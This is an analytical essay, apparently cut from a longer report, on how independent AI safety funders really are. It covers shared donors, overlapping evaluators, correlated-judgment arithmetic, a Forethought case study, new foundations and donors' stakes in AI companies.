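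These sums cover all AI safety work, much of it technical, so funding for strategy research could be more concentrated or less. They also don't measure how independently funders judge proposals, since two of Coefficient's investigators may disagree about a proposal and two small funders may ask the same person for advice.

### Where the donors overlap

Of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, Jaan Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz the remaining $29.03 million. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are also the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds, though the Future of Life Institute was a second funder in late 2023.

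The same two men helped launch Lightcone Commons. According to its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Together, these amounts made up 62% of the roughly $24 million on the first list of pledges. The round has since grown to about $45 million, and the platform no longer publishes most funders' amounts, so their share may now be quite different.

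LTFF and the ARM Fund each contributed about $2 million to that round. LTFF had previously received some of Tallinn's money. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports $675,000 from him through SFF, when LTFF was making $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients. A project that lists SFF, LTFF and Lightcone Commons as supporters may therefore get much of its money from one or two people.

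The donors behind AISTOF and Manifund are harder to trace. Manifund describes AISTOF as a fund with several donors but doesn't name them. AISTOF's founder, JueYan Zhang, chooses its grants with the equivalent of about one full-time staff member. In the first ten months of 2026, AISTOF made $2.77 million of grants through its account on Manifund, where all donors together gave $7.05 million. If that total includes AISTOF's grants, AISTOF accounts for 39% of the money that a reader might attribute to Manifund's many regrantors. Manifund's public index of regrants lists who chose each project but not who supplied the regrantors' budgets.

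BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, is more closely tied to an older funder, Coefficient. Coefficient gave it $25.6 million in 2025, 36% of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised. In September 2026, Coefficient also handed BlueDot its grant program for people changing careers. Different staff now handle those applications, but some of the money they spend is still Coefficient's.

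Coefficient's staff, SFF's recommenders and Lightcone's evaluators all advise on Moskovitz's money, but they can reach different conclusions about the same paper. However, he can decide how much weight to give each of them, and a donor's own objections can override all three. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation over a recipient's public statements, and its two funders declined to pay the rest of the grant, so the recommenders' opinion of the research no longer mattered.

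Funders that share a donor can also lose money at the same time. If Moskovitz had stopped giving before the 2026 round, SFF would have lost 46% of its money and Coefficient would have lost its main source.

### The same judges at several funders

Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 evaluators by November 1. At least eight of them have also chosen grants for another funder in this field.

| Lightcone Commons evaluator | Work for other funders |
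|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SFF recommender four times; Manifund regrantor |
| Scott Alexander | SFF recommender in 2024; runs his own program, ACX Grants |
| Nate Soares | SFF recommender in 2025 |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | SFF recommender in 2026 |
| Richard Ngo | Manifund regrantor |
| Oliver Habryka | Former LTFF manager; ran Lightspeed Grants; helped build SFF's software |
| Caleb Parikh | Head of LTFF until it closed; runs the ARM Fund; advises the Transformative AI Fund |
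| Lowe Lundin | Head of the Transformative AI Fund |

Alexander also wrote in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate grants for SFF this year. Parikh's funds supplied about $4 million to the round in which he was also an evaluator. This is a normal way for a fund to take part, but it means that endorsements from the ARM Fund and Parikh are hardly separate.

Some of these ties go back to at least 2021. The five people who reported on LTFF's grants that July included Habryka, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave. Hubinger later made the largest of Manifund's early grants to Timaeus. Gleave leads the research group FAR AI, which now advises SFF's managers on other people's grants.

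Funders of technical work have similar links to one another. Zhang of AISTOF sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' program on trustworthy AI, along with Ajeya Cotra, a former program director at Coefficient. The person who led Schmidt's AI safety program moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

Suppose two panels of six have three members in common and everybody's errors are otherwise unrelated. The errors in the panels' average scores will then correlate at 0.5, since half of each average comes from the same people. Replacing the three shared members would bring the correlation down to zero. But if any two judges' errors correlate at 0.3, even two panels with nobody in common will have average errors that correlate at:

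(6 × 0.3) / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72

Averaging does not remove the error that judges share, so two panels that share this error are only about as informative as 1.16 independent panels. Hiring new people therefore does less to make a funder independent than hiring people who make different mistakes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) brings in new recommenders. It named six of its 12 recommenders in 2024 and nine of 12 in 2025, and only three people were named in both years, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the 2025 announcement. All three served in the two smaller tracks, so none of the four main-track recommenders named in 2025 had been named in 2024. Some recommenders were anonymous in each year, so actual turnover could be lower.

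### Shared applications and verdicts

Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund that distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 applications in the summer of 2026. Sharing applications saves researchers from filling in the same form repeatedly and gives rejected proposals another reader. But several funders then start from the same text, so a second funder would add more by talking to people the applicant hadn't mentioned.

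Sharing verdicts is riskier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its recommenders wanted to see beyond the money Tallinn provided. The list helps a donor who has no time to investigate, but if that donor funds a project from it, the next funder should treat the two grants as one opinion.

SFF's managers also began consulting some of the groups that apply for its money. The organization that runs SFF, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), can refuse to process a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026, it asked nine organizations for a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 disputed grants. SFC had previously worked with these organizations or recommended funding for them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). SFC typically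 tells recommenders and speculators how many opinions were positive and negative, but keeps each organization's answer private.

The panel has no vote, and groups that work on a subject may well spot dangers that outsiders miss. But a recommender who is short of time could easily defer to the panel if, say, seven opinions were negative and two positive. If six recommenders do so, they will all repeat any mistake the panel makes. The organizations on the panel may also compete for money with the groups they are judging.

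FAR AI, one of the four organizations that agreed to be named, shows how closely funders and grantees can be connected. SFF recommended $919,000 for it in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. All three may have judged FAR AI's work on its merits, but when FAR AI advises SFC, its opinion carries weight partly because these funders chose to fund it.

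SFF's recommenders are less exposed to the opinions of professional grantmakers, if only because they lack information, a problem that *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes. This probably makes their errors larger but less like Coefficient's. SFF could give them facts, such as whether a group delivered its last report, and still keep most of their independence by withholding other funders' conclusions until they have entered their own scores.

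Outsiders can learn very little about where Longview Philanthropy gets its opinions. It sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, which lets it support confidential projects. In the comments on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, one of its grantmakers agreed that "there isn't great public evidence that we're doing useful work", and offered to share much more with people seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety or closely advising someone who was. Those donors may be able to find out whether Longview investigated a project itself, but a funder who sees only Longview's name on a list of supporters can't.

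### What each funder is willing to support

Funders with the same donors may still apply different criteria. Habryka said he decided to build Lightcone Commons after SFF blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organizations in 2026. He estimated, in a conversation with Chen, the head of Manifund (*Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*), that about 25 organizations had expected this money and that the delayed grants totaled between $3 million and $10 million. He thought SFF's managers were too averse to risk and imposed too many of their own opinions on a system meant to represent many.

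SFC's chief executive acknowledged part of this in September, writing that the process had caused confusion and delays and that SFC had not processed some grants evaluators recommended. SFC says it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Lightcone Commons has no such rule and no veto, so an advocacy group that SFC turned away had a real second chance there, even though Tallinn and Moskovitz helped fund both rounds.

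Other differences in criteria matter more for research. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. Macroscopic is interested in cooperation between advanced AI systems and in whether such systems have welfare. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026 by the German investor Jan Beckers, would rather fund promising people than predefined projects. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

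A funder who shares Tallinn's priorities may overrate a paper on licensing AI developers, while one who fears that licensing would drive development abroad may underrate it. When both judge the work, these errors partly cancel out. In SFF's 2025 round, the Main Track recommended nothing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, while the Fairness Track recommended $154,000. The Main and Freedom tracks together recommended about $1 million for RAND's center on technology and security policy, while the Fairness Track recommended nothing. Conflict-of-interest rules can also produce gaps between tracks. The Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Main Track only $46,000, but the institute's president, Soares, sat on the Main Track. SFF's recommenders declare conflicts of interest and vote on whether a colleague should step aside, which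 may have lowered the Main Track's figure.

Nearly all the funders in the table also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within a few decades, and that research or policy work done now can make one less likely. If they are wrong about which dangers are most urgent, their disagreements over countries and policies will not reveal it.

### How many judgments support Forethought?

Five of Manifund's regrantors gave Forethought, a strategy research group, $365,000 in February 2026. SFF had recommended $103,000 for it in 2025, and the group's leader has said that Longview and Coefficient Giving both evaluated it and were recommending it to donors. That makes eight endorsements, counting each regrantor separately.

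The regrantors' endorsements are the easiest to examine because Manifund publishes them.

| Regrantor | Amount | Public reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $200,000 | Asked Forethought to apply; values its high-level thinking about what people should do |
| Ethan Perez | $100,000 | Forethought's work changed the direction of his own research |
| Alexandra Bates | $50,000 | Some of the best strategy work on AI, from a group that seems short of money |
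| Lauren Mangla | $10,000 | None listed |
| Ryan Kidd | $5,000 | None listed |

Manifund's index lists the newest grants first and puts Nanda's below the other four, which suggests that he gave first. If so, the other donors could have seen that a respected colleague had committed $200,000. Perez had his own evidence, because he could say what the research had done for him. Bates gave a reason based on reading the work, but Nanda's judgment may have influenced hers. A later donor would learn almost nothing new from the remaining two grants.

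SFF's recommendation came earlier and from a different group of people. All three tracks contributed to the $103,000 recommended for Forethought, but this was only about a quarter of the average recommendation in that round. Forethought received 0.3% of the money SFF recommended and about 18% of what Manifund's regrantors gave in their 2025 cycle. This is some evidence that the regrantors weren't simply copying SFF. SFF's recommenders may have liked the research less, or expected other donors to fund it.

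Longview and Coefficient presumably did the most thorough investigations, but neither has published its reasoning. A donor can't tell whether the two read the same papers, spoke to the same referees or knew of each other's conclusions. If both recommend Forethought, the second recommendation might reflect new evidence or just repeat the first.

Perhaps five of the eight endorsements involved substantial separate work: Longview's, Coefficient's, SFF's, Nanda's and Perez's. Five opinions are worth 2.8 independent ones under the formula for correlated judges if their errors correlate at 0.2, and 1.7 if they correlate at 0.5. Nobody knows the actual correlation. Forethought may still be an excellent choice, but a new donor should count the eight endorsements as two or three independent opinions.

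Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, is missing from the list. It told Coefficient that Forethought didn't fit its preferences at the time, but Coefficient kept recommending the group to other donors. Coefficient's staff were therefore independent enough to keep backing a group that their main donor had declined to fund, though Forethought still had to find the money elsewhere. A donor who saw no grant from Good Ventures might have wrongly concluded that Coefficient's investigators had turned Forethought down.

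*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests that Coefficient publish a list of projects that its grantmakers consider good but that Moskovitz doesn't want to fund. Other donors could then see which projects were refused for reasons other than quality. The list might also embarrass some groups, since readers would wonder why Moskovitz objected.

### Grants that larger funders would not make

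Smaller funders often support work that larger ones avoid. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000 in the 2025 cycle. Mangla said Lightcone has a harder time getting money from "the usual suspects", and Thomas Larsen said it can't get funding from many of the usual places. SFF, however, had recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025. Apart Research got $115,000 from four regrantors when its funding was about to run out. One of them, Gavin Leech, said several similar groups struggle to get support from institutions.

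Regrantors have also backed subjects that a cautious foundation might find too strange. Three of them together gave $80,000 to research on *acausal interactions*, in which AI systems that can't communicate consider how the others would reason. Larsen gave $40,000 of it after asking several people he trusted, who all praised the team. The grant was bold, but his sources may well have belonged to the same small group who take the subject seriously.

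These examples show that the smaller funders don't just copy Coefficient's grantees. They are weaker evidence of independent judgment, because funders also divide up the work. According to a footnote in *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund "for various reasons". Suppose a Coefficient investigator and a regrantor agree that two projects are excellent, but Good Ventures is willing to pay for only one. The regrantor will fund the other, so their grants won't overlap even though they agree about both projects.

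Two funders may also support the same group for unrelated reasons, as Perez and SFF's recommenders might have done with Forethought. Finding out whether funders disagree would require comparing their opinions of the same applications, including the ones they didn't fund. Many groups probably applied to both SFF and Lightcone Commons in 2026. If the two platforms compared scores from evaluators who took part in only one of them, they would learn more about how independent their judgments are than they could from any list of grants.

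### Foundations and governments outside the network

Some new money comes from institutions with different staff and traditions. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, set up the pooled fund Humanity AI in October 2025 and have promised $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin 2026) describes a first round in May 2026 that included grants of $500,000 to the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and an AI program at the Council on Foreign Relations.

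The article, on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, counts 12 grants of $500,000 but names ten recipients. Ten seems more likely, since ten such grants, plus a $3 million grant for public education on AI and $10 million for a later open call, add up to $18 million, almost exactly the announced total.

Humanity AI supports research on AI governance and policy. A researcher studying how governments should regulate automated decisions on loans or hiring now has a large funder whose money and staff are largely separate from Coefficient's. Counting Humanity AI's work as AI safety, at $100 million a year, would raise the effective number of funders in 2026 from 3.0 to 3.3.

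Humanity AI offers little check on Coefficient's judgment, however independent it is, because the two mostly consider different proposals. For example, Humanity AI could decide that a paper on how an AI treaty might prevent a catastrophe is outside its priorities, and the paper would then get no second opinion. Pooling also has a drawback, because the ten foundations make one decision together on grants from the pool. When several of them ran their own AI programs in 2024 and early 2025, an applicant whom Ford rejected could try Mellon.

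Schmidt Sciences, financed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds mainly university researchers. It spent about $10 million on 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Its academic focus probably gives it different applicants from Manifund's, although its advisory board includes people from AISTOF and people formerly at Coefficient. The grants are for technical subjects such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, so they don't help strategy researchers.

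The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has an unusually large and formal review. Its first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's team helped the 101 applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The grants went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, and some of these recipients may never have met a regrantor.

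This project is probably the best example of a new funder with new judges. It funds alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, rather than research on what governments should do. Its backers still overlap with other funders. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences contributed to its £27 million, as did several AI companies, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million.

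Strategy researchers have therefore gained less from the new funders than their number suggests. The funders most separate from the older network, Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project, support technical work, and Humanity AI supports a different kind of policy research. Most of the newcomers that might pay for a paper on catastrophic risk share donors or judges with the older funders. Astralis and the GTR AI Safety Fund may be the main exceptions. Astralis has well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, and the GTR fund depends on Beckers's promise of €50 million over three to seven years. Neither is fully separate, since Astralis's website quotes Beckers in support of it, and SFF has supported the Simon Institute, one of Astralis's best-known grantees in AI governance.

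### Donors with a stake in AI companies

A funder can be independent of Coefficient, Tallinn and their advisers and still have a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience program, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. As of November 1, the foundation had no way for outsiders to apply for AI safety money and had not published a list of its AI safety grants, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it supports research that might hurt the company.

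If a foundation has a $200 billion stake in an AI company and funds a paper that leads to a rule lowering the company's value by 1%, the foundation loses $2 billion. That is eight times what the OpenAI Foundation might spend on AI safety in 2026. The foundation's staff could be honest and still find the arguments against such a rule a little more convincing. They might also prefer safe technical projects to a study of whether governments should slow down AI.

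Adding more donors with shares in AI companies will not correct a bias they all have. Different advisers will not help either if the donors choose ones who share their optimism about the companies.

Much more money of this kind may be coming. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could eventually amount to tens of billions of dollars, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* (2026). In February 2026, the company pledged $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Donors with Anthropic shares may sincerely want good regulation, but they will have a financial interest in which regulation counts as good. The problem also affects established donors, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

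Mowshowitz expects many of the new donors to be busy people who know little about grantmaking. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he warns that such donors tend to give to cautious regranting organizations that "make correlated mistakes", and he recommends Lightcone Commons as an alternative. But if most new donors choose from its existing evaluators instead of bringing their own, a hundred of them could follow the same 15 people, and a mistake by the most popular evaluator would affect far more money than it does now.

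Some funders have taken steps against financial conflicts. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from companies their policy grants might affect. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This excludes some of the richest potential donors in the field, but Astralis still hopes to give away about $100 million this year.

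A strategy group that takes such money can partly protect itself by asking for several years' funding in advance and keeping full control over what it publishes. In its work on seizures of power, Forethought has to consider what the leaders of AI companies could do. It would be much better able to publish an unwelcome answer if no single company's shareholders could end its funding the following year.
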